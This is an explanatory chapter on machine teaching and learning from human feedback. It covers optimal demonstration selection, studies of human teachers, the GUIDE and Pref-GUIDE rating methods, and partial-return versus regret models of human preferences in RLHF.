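Suppose Fido's owner minds walking on a grass tile three times as much as on a path tile. Fido knows only that each kind of tile has a penalty between 0 and 1, with no discounting. In one demonstration, the owner can get home by crossing either 4 grass tiles or 5 path tiles, and she takes the path. The penalty for grass must therefore be at least 1.25 times the penalty for path, which leaves 40% of the possible pairs of penalties. If she instead starts where the choice is between 4 grass tiles and 11 path tiles, and still takes the path, the ratio must be at least 2.75, which leaves only 18%. She could then add a second demonstration where the choice is between 4 grass tiles and 13 path tiles, and cross the grass. The ratio can then be at most 3.25,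 and the 11-tile and 13-tile demonstrations together leave 2.8%.

All of these demonstrations are correct, but the easy choice between 4 and 5 tiles teaches Fido little, because people with very different feelings about grass would make the same choice. The most informative demonstrations start where two routes are almost equally good.

### Picking demonstrations one at a time

Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the share of weightings left. They estimate it by drawing many weightings at random and counting those that satisfy every inequality so far. Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further ahead:

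1. For each possible starting state, find the routes that the teacher's policy would take.
2. Work out how many weightings each route would rule out.
3. Demonstrate the route that rules out the most.
4. Repeat until the share of weightings left is small enough.

This greedy algorithm can miss the best combination of demonstrations, but a standard theorem limits the loss. A demonstration never rules out more weightings late in the lesson than it would have earlier, since other demonstrations may already have ruled out some of the same ones. Under that condition, the theorem guarantees that a greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would achieve. The paper applies the theorem to the share of weightings left, written as a negative number, which would mean that the greedy algorithm beats the best possible set. The theorem makes sense only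 for the share ruled out, and its guarantee for that share is rather weak. If the best set leaves 1% of weightings, the greedy one could leave as many as 37%.

In practice the algorithm did well on the paper's four navigation tasks. To perform about as well as learners taught by the algorithm, learners given correct demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks and about 8 times as many on the other two.

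The advice to start near a tie depends on the teacher never making a mistake. If Fido's owner misjudges the distance and crosses the grass where the path takes 11 tiles, Fido will rule out every ratio above 2.75, including the true one. She is most likely to make this mistake when the routes are nearly tied, so a learner that allowed for mistakes would treat her choice there as weak evidence. The best starting point would then be somewhat further from the tie.

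Brown and Niekum (2018) found in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm can also stop too early. Suppose two routes are exactly tied and the algorithm demonstrates both. Fido now knows that grass costs exactly three times as much as path. If the garden also contains gravel, the remaining weightings form a flat plane in a three-dimensional space. A plane has no volume, so the algorithm counts the uncertainty as zero and stops without having taught Fido anything about gravel.

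Their alternative is to list the inequalities that define the teacher's policy and choose demonstrations until the demonstrations cover them all. Any weighting that satisfies these inequalities leads to the right behaviour, so the teacher doesn't need to narrow the weights further. On 20 random maps with eight features, learners taught this way chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states, compared with 19% to 31% for the older algorithm, depending on how carefully it estimated the volume. The people in the 2012 study taught on much simpler maps, but the "optimal" teacher they were compared with is optimal only by its own measure.

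### Eighty people and a robot on another planet

Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to teach a robot to find its way around another planet. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the best route from there to a target, so participants chose only where to start. In Tasks 1 and 2, people could give one demonstration. In Tasks 3 and 4, they could give several but were supposed to use as few as possible. The teacher who trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4.

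Half the participants read only an instruction to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received *teaching guidance*, a short explanation of what makes a path informative. It advised them to show the robot every type of terrain and which way to go where there were several good alternatives, because a path teaches the robot less when the alternatives are obviously bad.

| Task | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, guidance | Uncertainty left, no guidance | Uncertainty left, guidance | Uncertainty left by the algorithm |
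|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2: dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3: two targets of equal value | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4: one target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Only 5 of the 40 people without guidance taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 with it. By a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker. According to the paper's text, only Task 3 showed a significant reduction in uncertainty, but the table gives p < 0.05 for Task 2 and p = 0.07 for Task 3. The test statistics match the table.

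Guidance seems to have helped some people a lot and others hardly at all. In Task 2, four of the ten guided teachers matched the algorithm, so the other six must have left an uncertainty of about 0.5 on average, close to the 0.54 left by people without guidance. Some participants thought the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the goal. A few worked out a good strategy for themselves, including one who tried "to involve as many crossroads as possible".

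The gap between 0.30 and 0.0006 shows that people chose much less informative demonstrations than the algorithm did, but the study doesn't report how well the robots would have navigated after these lessons. A learner can be very uncertain about the weights and still behave correctly if the weightings it hasn't ruled out all lead to the same routes.

### Teaching Simon what a house is

Cakmak had already studied people's choice of examples with Andrea Thomaz, who ran the Sophie's Kitchen experiments. For *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), they asked people to teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise a "house" made of two paper shapes. The top piece had to be a pink triangle and the bottom piece a square of any colour, and either piece could be any size.

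Five examples are enough to teach this. The teacher first shows Simon one house, which leaves 64 possible definitions. She then shows him another house that differs in all three irrelevant features, which leaves 8. Finally, she shows him three things that are not houses, each with just one relevant feature changed. Each halves the number of definitions, until only the right one is left.

Of the 24 people who taught Simon without instructions, 6 narrowed the possible definitions to one, using about 11 examples on average. Only 2 of the 24 gave an example as informative as the second house.

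In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples and questions as possible. The quality of their examples hardly changed, so the shortfall was not simply due to carelessness. They gave another ten people step-by-step instructions for the optimal strategy, but only one taught the concept in five examples. Seven handled the positive examples well. People had more trouble with the negative ones because, after changing a relevant feature, they gave it a third value instead of moving on to another feature. Simon had already learned that this feature mattered, so the extra example added no information.

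Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. Participants taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Without guidance, 17 of 80 people gave examples that fitted only the correct definition, and one of them used the minimum number of examples. With step-by-step guidance, 41 of 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the minimum. Yet 57 of the guided teachers reported no problems with the instructions, so many people must have made mistakes without noticing. Others said they had lost track of which features they had already changed.

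Looser advice to choose borderline examples also helped. For instance, guided participants teaching a program to recognise polar bears showed it more pictures of other animals in snow. They were ahead after five examples in that task, but the unguided participants caught up by the end because they gave enough examples to cover the cases they had missed earlier.

### Showing is different from doing

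People who fall far short of an optimal teacher may still teach much better than they would by accident. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were trying to teach a task with people who were only trying to do it.

They model a teacher who thinks about what an observer would conclude from each path. If an observer who sees path j would assign probability P(R | j) to the true reward function R, the teacher chooses j with probability

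P(show j) ∝ P(R | j)^α

where α sets how strongly she favours the more revealing paths. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a goal, and someone heading there takes each of them 40% of the time. Someone heading for a different goal would stray onto the inner route 10% of the time, but onto the outer route only 2% of the time. An observer with no prior reason to favour either goal would be 80% sure of the right one after seeing the inner route and 95% sure after seeing the outer one. A person who just wants to get there has no reason to prefer either route. A teacher with α = 10 takes the outer route nearly six times as often as the inner one.

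The first of two experiments, each with 60 participants, used a grid with three possible goals. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing a partner the goal's location took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just collecting the reward. In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or take away points. People who were showing the task walked over safe tiles of more colours and went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for people who were just doing the task, but both groups earned about the same number of points.

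A reviewer of *Showing versus Doing* (2016) for NIPS (now NeurIPS) raised the possibility that people who were teaching had merely behaved more randomly. The published paper tests this and finds that the teaching model fitted the teachers' paths better than a model of someone just doing the task, even when the researchers allowed the second model to be more random. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also inferred the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from those of people just doing the task, although it assumes that demonstrators are not trying to teach.

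These findings don't conflict with the poor results in the navigation study, because Ho and colleagues compared teachers with people who weren't teaching, whereas Cakmak and Lopes compared teachers with an algorithm. The results may also differ because teachers in the coloured grid had more ways to make their point, such as stepping from one safe tile to another and back. In the navigation study, the program drew the route, so teachers could choose only the starting square.

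A learner could make use of people's efforts to be informative. Brown and Niekum built one that favors explanations that make a demonstration look well chosen as well as correct. If its teacher could easily have shown that she likes one terrain better than another but didn't, it infers that she probably has no such preference. It learned faster than a standard learner when their own algorithm chose the demonstrations. It could easily go wrong with ordinary people, who may leave something out because they didn't think of it. SABL faced the same risk when it assumed the wrong reason for a trainer's silence.

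### Poor examples or the wrong idea of the learner?

A teacher may understand the learner well and still choose uninformative examples. Most of the people who had the five-step strategy for teaching Simon knew what kind of example he needed but went wrong when they tried to produce it.

Cakmak and Thomaz point out that the examples people gave in their studies were not optimal for the learner they were teaching but might be for another. Many participants changed one irrelevant feature at a time, which would help a human pupil who might otherwise miss some of the changes. Many also began with easy, typical examples, as teachers often do with people.

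The mistakes in the navigation study seem to include both kinds. A demonstration that starts right next to the goal would teach almost any learner very little. The longest path covers the most squares, so it is a sensible choice for a robot that copies what it sees. It is a poor choice only for a robot that infers the cost of each terrain. We don't know how many people had the wrong robot in mind, because nobody asked them to predict what the robot would learn. The same question remains open for the trainers of Q-learning dogs, who did best with short-sighted dogs.

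The right signal for a learner is sometimes one that hardly anyone would think of giving. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) had 20 people rate the movements of a robot arm learning to reach a target. The robot added up future rewards itself, so each rating had to describe only the immediate cost, which depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, but not its direction. One large movement that took the arm straight to the target therefore deserved the lowest possible rating, though most people would surely have called it "good".

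Half of the participants practised with a display that showed the ideal rating next to their own. Their rating errors on the practised skill fell by 83%, and the error in the robot's movements fell by 89%. The group without the display didn't improve significantly. Rating errors in the group with the display also fell by 64% on a skill they hadn't practised. The paper reports a 70% improvement in the robot's performance on that skill, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). People can evidently learn to give signals that suit an unfamiliar learner, but the evidence that this helps the robot with a new task is weak.

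The learner can also make the difficult choices. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a person could show Simon the two houses, which most people managed once they knew the strategy, and that Simon could then ask about the relevant features. The robot in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) asks for demonstrations from particular starting positions, and the study is designed to measure whether people choose better positions themselves afterwards.

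### An ideal teacher with several kinds of feedback

Besides giving demonstrations, a teacher can show what she wants by comparing two stretches of behaviour, correcting one, or stopping the learner partway through. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out what an ideal teacher would do with these extra options. If she never makes a mistake, each of them gives the learner the same sort of inequality as before. Stopping the learner, for example, means that staying put is better than what it was about to do.

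With few signals, demonstrations narrow the possible weights the most. A single demonstration shows that the teacher's action was at least as good as every alternative in each state along the way, whereas a comparison gives only one inequality. In a small test grid, comparisons came close to demonstrations only after 15 or more signals. With unlimited signals, however, comparisons leave the least uncertainty, because they can rank any two stretches of behaviour, including two bad ones or two with different starting points, which a demonstration of the best route can't do.

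Larian and colleagues also prove that feedback in one place may not be enough, however much the teacher gives. If Fido's garden has no gravel, no form of feedback there can teach him how strongly to avoid it. Their ideal teacher therefore starts with the place that can establish the most new inequalities and adds others until together they cover everything the available places can teach. She then selects the most informative signals within those places.

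They tested this strategy on 50 grids that shared the same reward function, keeping 10 of them out of the lessons. With each of the four kinds of feedback, the learners had no *regret* on the unseen grids, meaning that they did as well as possible from the same starting point. Learners that received the same number of signals, spread at random over the available grids, did much worse. The strategy also worked well in a second set of grids containing lava, although maps of the individual grids show that learners taught only by being stopped still made serious errors in many of them.

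The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true reward function and never made a mistake. A person would have to find the informative places herself and judge correctly between nearly tied options. She might also want to use signals that the program doesn't have. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted the ways people said they would teach a robot into categories that included praise and punishment and telling the robot facts about its task, as well as demonstrations and corrections.

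## GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: using live ratings as reward

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a learner that adds up its trainer's signals as reward, although much of the evidence so far counts against doing so. Its discount factor is 0.99, and at that value Knox and Stone's simulated car failed with feedback from 18 of 19 trainers. Yet 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks used GUIDE to train agents that did well in visual mazes.

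### A rating for every step

A GUIDE trainer hovers her mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons, and the pointer's position gives a rating between −1 and 1. The agent receives a rating on every step, so it never has to interpret missing feedback. A trainer whose attention wanders presumably keeps sending her last rating. TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions, but GUIDE matches each rating to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested this delay on themselves and chose two seconds for one game and one second for the others.

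GUIDE then adds the rating to whatever reward the game gives:

r = trainer's rating + game's reward

A standard actor-critic algorithm, DDPG, maximises the discounted sum of r. While the trainer is rating, a second neural network learns to predict her ratings from what the agent sees and does. When she leaves, this network supplies the ratings so the agent can continue training.

The agents played three games, seeing only images. In Bowling, they scored a point for each pin they knocked down in ten rolls. In Find Treasure, they explored a maze that was mostly hidden at first, earning 10 points for reaching the treasure and losing 1 for each step. Hide-and-Seek used the same scoring, but the agents had to catch an opponent that moved away from them. Attempts at both maze games ended after 15 seconds. People trained each agent for ten minutes, or five in Bowling according to the later Pref-GUIDE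 paper, and the network then took over.

All the methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the mazes, GUIDE agents had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG agents trained on the game's reward alone, and they reached the same level in half the time. On average across all 50 trainers, they also beat c-Deep TAMER, a short-sighted learner based on Deep TAMER, by up to 40 percentage points.

The last comparison doesn't show that ratings work better as reward than as verdicts, because the c-Deep TAMER agents learned from button presses instead of continuous ratings and didn't use the game's reward. Testing this would require giving both learners the same ratings and the same access to the game's reward.

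### Why didn't praise lead the agents in circles?

The most likely reason is the penalty for each step. Until the agent reaches the treasure, it loses 1 point per step and gains at most 1 from its trainer, so no loop can produce a net gain.

Suppose a trainer rates aimless wandering at +0.5 and the final step at +1. The agent is next to the treasure and has 30 steps left, which is about 15 seconds if it acts twice a second. With γ = 0.99, its choices are worth:

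| Source of reward | Take the treasure | Wander for 30 steps | Wander for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Ratings and 10 for the treasure | 11 | 13 | 50 |
| Ratings, 10 for the treasure and −1 per step | 11 | −13 | −50 |

The step penalty is enough to stop the agent from wandering, but the treasure's 10 points aren't. The time limit also reduces the value of wandering if the algorithm treats running out of time as the end of all reward. Discounting doesn't help much, because a reward 30 steps away still keeps 74% of its value.

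This protection depends on the relative size of the two rewards. If GUIDE multiplied every rating by 3, wandering would earn 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 per step, so the problem would return. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), which used people's brain signals as feedback, reports that agents did better with a feedback weight of 0.7 than with 0.1 or 0.4, but cautions that the best weight may depend on the task and on how reliably the system decodes the signals.

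Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that add to a task's reward from methods that replace it. GUIDE adds live ratings to the task's reward, whereas Knox and Stone's frog had only its trainer's signals, so GUIDE's success doesn't contradict the frog's failures.

The games also give the agent few chances to collect reward by repeating a loop. Bowling ends after ten rolls, whatever the agent does. In the mazes, the agent's view records where it has been, so if the trainer praises it for uncovering new ground, it can't earn that praise again by walking back and forth. Such praise is close to the safe form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues described, with the uncovered area as the potential.

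Zhang and colleagues tested a different explanation, that ratings help the agent explore. An agent learning from the game alone loses a point per step wherever it goes, so it gets no guidance until it happens to find the treasure. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents uncovered the maze faster than agents without ratings, though the difference had largely disappeared by the end of training. The 15 trainers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained these GUIDE agents, so the average trainer's effect may be smaller.

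*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found something similar in a task where an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. More reinforcement learning alone didn't help an agent that always failed. With enough feedback about the task, it learned to succeed, and it kept succeeding when it went back to learning from the goal's reward alone. That feedback wasn't a live rating, but the result shows that temporary guidance can have a lasting effect. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) goes further by using human feedback only to decide where the agent explores. The agent learns its policy separately, using what it finds while exploring, so mistaken feedback may slow learning but doesn't become part of the agent's goal.

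The exploration result is the only direct evidence for any of these explanations. The effects of the step penalty, the time limit and the visual record are inferences from the rules of the games. Removing the step penalty would be a simple test, since generous trainers should then produce more agents that wander. The agents may also not have trained long enough to discover loops, as Knox and Stone's poorer planners sometimes did better than good ones. But in the Pref-GUIDE study, agents trained for another 50 minutes in the mazes, and the best kind overtook agents with a reward designed by experts.

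### Differences between trainers

Before training the agents, people took six short tests, which included reacting to a change of colour, predicting where a moving ball would go and rotating shapes in their heads. Those with higher scores trained better agents. The mental rotation and shape-fitting tests were the best predictors overall, while quick reactions were associated with success in Hide-and-Seek.

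Some of this may reflect trainers' timing rather than their judgment. GUIDE assumes the same delay for everyone, so a slow trainer's ratings will often apply to the wrong actions, especially in a fast game. With six tests and three games, a few correlations could also arise by chance. *CREW* (2024), which describes the software behind GUIDE, reports a similar pattern for 50 people who trained c-Deep TAMER agents but draws no general conclusion from it.

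### A standard that moves

The network that replaces the trainer predicts her rating only from what the agent sees and does. But in *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) argue that people's standards shift during a session. A trainer might praise an agent for exploring at first, then mark it down for exploring once she expects it to head for the treasure.

Suppose a trainer rates each move by its quality minus her current standard. Exploring a new corridor has a quality of 0.3, and heading for a visible treasure has a quality of 0.7. At the start, her standard is 0, so she rates them +0.3 and +0.7. Ten minutes later, her standard has risen to 0.6, so she rates them −0.3 and +0.1. If 90% of the exploring happened at the start and 90% of the heading for treasure happened at the end, the average ratings are +0.24 for exploring and +0.16 for heading for treasure. A network that learns these averages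 will score exploring higher, even though heading for treasure is the better move.

Comparing ratings from nearly the same moment avoids most of this error. A standard that rises steadily by 0.6 in ten minutes rises by only 0.005 in five seconds, while the two moves differ by 0.4. Pref-GUIDE therefore turns the ratings into comparisons:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds.
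2. It compares every pair of them, which gives 45 comparisons, and prefers the behaviour with the higher rating.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the whole range, it counts them as a tie.
4. It moves the window forward by one rating and repeats the process.

Finally, it trains a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred behaviour. Other researchers use the same method when people compare whole trajectories or answers, but here the trainer never makes a comparison herself.

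The conversion loses some information. Comparisons can't show whether a reward should be above or below zero, since adding 2 to every score leaves all the preferences the same. But in a maze with a penalty of 1 per step, adding 2 could reward the agent for wandering. Behaviours that never occur within five seconds of each other are also never compared directly. And if a trainer suddenly changes her standard, for example when the treasure comes into view, some comparisons within the window will still be wrong.

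### Fifty opinions instead of one

Ji and Chen reused the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and changed only the training that followed the live feedback. They tested two versions. Pref-GUIDE Individual learns a separate reward model from each person's ratings, and Pref-GUIDE Voting has all 50 models vote on each comparison. If 35 models favour the first behaviour, 10 favour the second and 5 give a tie, the first gets a score of (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward model then learns from these scores, so it can account for how strongly the models agree.

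The paper shows the sizes of the gains only in charts, but the text describes how the methods ranked. With the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best in every game with both groups, and in the two mazes it also beat the expert-designed reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper bound.

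Voting drew on much more data. GUIDE's stand-in learns from one person's ten minutes of feedback, while the 50 voters in a maze game represent more than eight hours. Averaging many models also tends to cancel their separate errors, even if the people who trained them agree. Ji and Chen partly controlled for this by training a single model on everyone's comparisons, which did well in Bowling but worse than voting in the mazes. They didn't test voting with 50 of GUIDE's original models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from voting and how much from comparisons.

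Ji and Chen also found that in Find Treasure, the 15 people with the highest test scores supplied 29.85% of the winning votes and the 15 with the lowest supplied 29.77%. They conclude that voting balances the groups and filters out noise from less consistent trainers. But if the lowest scorers' models were much noisier, those models should have been outvoted more often, so the test scores may be a poor guide to whose comparisons are reliable, at least in this game.

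### Is drift just policy-dependent feedback?

As evidence of drift, Ji and Chen report that behaviours that look alike often received very different ratings at different times. They used an image-recognition network to find similar stretches of play, some at least 100 time steps apart. The inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling than in the mazes.

Random errors would produce the same pattern, and so would details that matter to a trainer but hardly change the image. Evidence for a rising standard would have to show that trainers generally rate the same behaviour lower later on. Removing the five-second window made the agents worse, which suggests that ratings given far apart in time are harder to compare. But those ratings also tend to come from different mazes, while ratings from the same window often come from the same attempt.

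Even if the standard rises, the cause could be time or the agent's progress. Under MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage account, praise for a mediocre action should fade as the agent improves. In an ordinary session, the agent improves as time passes, so either cause would produce the same rise.

Showing trainers the same recorded clip several times would help separate them. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check. People rated a second set of AI-generated research ideas 0.29 points higher than the first, but they also rated an unchanged human-written idea 0.44 points higher the second time, so the apparent improvement was no larger than the drift in their judgment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recommends repeated ratings to measure random variation.

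A repeated clip isn't enough if the agent keeps improving, because its rating should fall under either explanation. The researchers would also have to control the agent's progress, for example by secretly replacing it with an earlier version:

| Agent's behaviour during the session | Rating of the clip if standards rise with time | Rating if standards follow the agent | Rating if variation is random |
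|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Falls | Falls | No trend |
| Stays the same | Falls | No trend | No trend |
| Gets worse | Falls | Rises | No trend |

The distinction matters for Pref-GUIDE because a standard that follows the agent's policy need not be the same in every state. If the standard rose equally for everything, the order of two ratings would never change, but a rise that differs between states can reverse it. When Fido tosses a coin on every tile of his corridor, a trainer who reports the exact advantage sends about 0.14 when he goes right from B and 0.26 when he goes right from C, so a comparison favours the step from C. Once he has learned always to go right on C but still tosses a coin elsewhere, the same steps get about 0.19 and 0, and the comparison favours the step from B, even though the two ratings are only a moment apart.

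Researchers could look for such reversals in existing data. *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) provides 31.2 GB of training checkpoints, and Ji and Chen say the checkpoints they used include the agents' stored experience. If the order and ratings can be recovered from that experience, researchers could also test whether ratings of similar behaviour change with elapsed time or with the agent's current success rate. The 50 agents improved at different speeds, which partly separates these two factors, though a slow agent may have had a trainer whose ratings were erratic from the start.

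## Preference comparisons: from robot trajectories to language models

Pref-GUIDE derived its comparisons from ratings, but a system can also ask people for comparisons directly. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, called *segments*, and picks the one she prefers. As with demonstrations, she doesn't have to turn her judgment into a number. An algorithm then fits a reward function to her choices, and a reinforcement learner learns to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues popularised this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

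A choice only ranks two segments. Inferring a reward function from many such rankings requires an assumption about how people choose, just as TAMER and COACH required one about what a "+1" means.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the segment that contains more reward. If we call the sum of the rewards in a segment its *partial return*, the probability that someone prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

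P(1 over 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Two equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible.

This assumption can fail when segments start or end in different places. Suppose Fido's corridor is longer than before, each step gives him a reward of −1, and he doesn't discount future rewards. One clip shows him walking from a tile five steps from home to a tile three steps from home, and the other shows the same walk in reverse. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which he walks towards home.

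Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy, a segment's regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, and

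P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

When chance plays no part, we can work out the regret from the two ends of the segment:

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Fido's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 when he walks towards home and −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 when he walks away. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has received no penalty. The other escapes a crash with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The first car is better by partial return, but the second is better by regret. Regret also doesn't depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a large reward, but it is still a bad decision by this measure because Q* averages over all possible draws.

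V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the negative of an advantage. COACH measures the advantage against the learner's current policy, whereas the regret model measures it against the best policy, a standard that doesn't change as the learner's policy changes. This is demanding for the person, who has to recognise the best behaviour.

### Choices in a delivery game

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

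They scored each model by its average *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57. Partial return therefore gave a typical choice a probability of about 54% and regret about 57%, so neither predicted individual choices very well. This is partly because people could also answer "same", and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

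Pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount provide clearer evidence. Within two groups of such pairs, people still tended to choose the segment that had done more to improve the van's position (a rank correlation of about 0.3), which partial return can't explain.

The regret model also needed less data. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, its reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model's did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Without a second batch of choices, which the researchers had collected purely to help it, the partial return model did worse than random driving.

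The researchers had taught these people the reward function, so the experiment shows how people turn known rewards into choices. Someone training a household robot may have no such function in mind.

### What the choices can't reveal

Even if people did judge by partial return, their choices might not contain enough information to recover what they want. Like Pref-GUIDE's comparisons, these choices can't determine the level of the rewards. If Fido's reward per step rises from −1 to +1, people's choices between equally long segments stay the same, but he now gets the most reward by never going home.

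Choices between outcomes may not show how much risk is worth taking either. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Someone who judges outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges the decision would favour the safe action when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11.

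Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of choices based on regret always contains enough information to recover the best policies. The regret model is therefore preferable both because it describes people somewhat better and because people who follow it make more informative choices.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Even so, most systems fit their reward function as if people judged by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what these systems learn if people judge by regret instead.

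Both formulas add up a number, g(s, a), over the steps of each segment and compare the totals. The g that best explains people's choices is the reward if they judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage, A*(s, a), if they judge by regret. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so when people judge by regret, the designers end up with an estimate of A* and call it a reward.

If the estimate is exact, this mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so a learner can collect at most 0, and only by choosing a best action every time. In the longer corridor, a step towards home has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. Each lap of pacing earns Fido −2, so he goes home. The discount factor doesn't change this. The advantage is what a learner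 receives under Ng and colleagues' safe form of reward shaping if the potential of each state is its true value.

In practice, though, the choices don't fix the level of this estimate either, and an added constant can change what a reward-maximising Fido does:

| Constant added | Step towards home | Step away | Total for one lap | Fido's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes home |
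| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes home |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Paces for ever |

The last row is a positive reward cycle, even though no trainer gave too much praise. If Fido took the action with the highest number on each tile, he would go home in all three cases, because the constant doesn't affect which number is highest. The opposite error, where every loop has a negative total, can spoil a task that ought to continue. In pole balancing, for example, a reward-maximising learner will let the pole fall to stop losing points.

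Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grids, with simulated people who judged by regret. Treating the estimate as reward gave a different result from taking the highest-rated action in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the total for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which method would do better. The mistake is therefore usually harmless in these grids, which may explain why a method with a doubtful theory of human choice has worked so well.

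Designers can reduce the risk by including segments that run past the end of the task and giving every later step a reward of 0. In the simulations, this brought the estimate for the best action closer to 0, but it didn't reach 0. Designers could also shift the estimates so that the best action in each state scores exactly 0, but this could produce the wrong behaviour if people were actually judging by partial return.

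### Changing the people instead of the model

In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers tried to make people's choices fit a chosen model. They used the delivery game again and tried three methods. One was to display each segment's partial return or regret beside it. Another was to teach people to calculate it, with practice and corrections. The last was to change only the wording of the question. The table shows how many choices matched the model the researchers were aiming for:

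| Method | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

As in the 2022 study, people's choices in every control group matched regret more often than partial return. Displaying the figures had large effects in both directions, but it isn't practical because it requires knowing the reward function, and then nobody would need to collect preferences.

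Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their choices towards partial return, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because many people already judge paths that way. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes made choices fit the regret model better.

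Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return and rated themselves worse at the calculation. But they agreed with their rule more often, giving it 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 from the partial return group. It may be easier to judge a decision by intuition than to calculate its regret.

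The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. The significance tests treat each choice as independent, so a few unusual people could have produced some of the smaller differences.

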